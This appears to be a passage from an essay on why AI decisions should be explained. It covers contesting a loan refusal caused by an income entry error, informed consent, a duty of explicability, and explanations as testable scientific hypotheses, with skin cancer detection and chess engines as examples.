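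An explanation can help people contest a decision even if they don't trust the model. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a clerk entered her income as $4,000 instead of $40,000. She can have the mistake corrected only if she learns that her income was the reason, and she is probably asking because she doesn't trust the model. *Attitudinal Tensions* also mentions informed consent as a reason to give explanations to the people a decision affects. Buijsman calls such reasons procedural and notes that some philosophers think they outweigh any improvement in outcomes. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) defends a duty to make algorithms explicable, which other duties can override. This duty serves the autonomy of decision-makers and the warranted trust of the people subject to their decisions, so it depends partly on trust.

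**Scientific understanding.** If an AI detects skin cancer accurately by using a feature that nobody had associated with the disease, an explanation that names the feature gives researchers a hypothesis to test. Robbins accepts this use because the explanation doesn't have to describe the model perfectly. Chess players could also learn from explanations, since even grandmasters sometimes can't see why a chess engine recommends a move. *Put it to the Test* (2025) argues that explanations can contribute to genuine scientific understanding if researchers make them testable. Researchers can then discard any that fail, however convincing they seemed.
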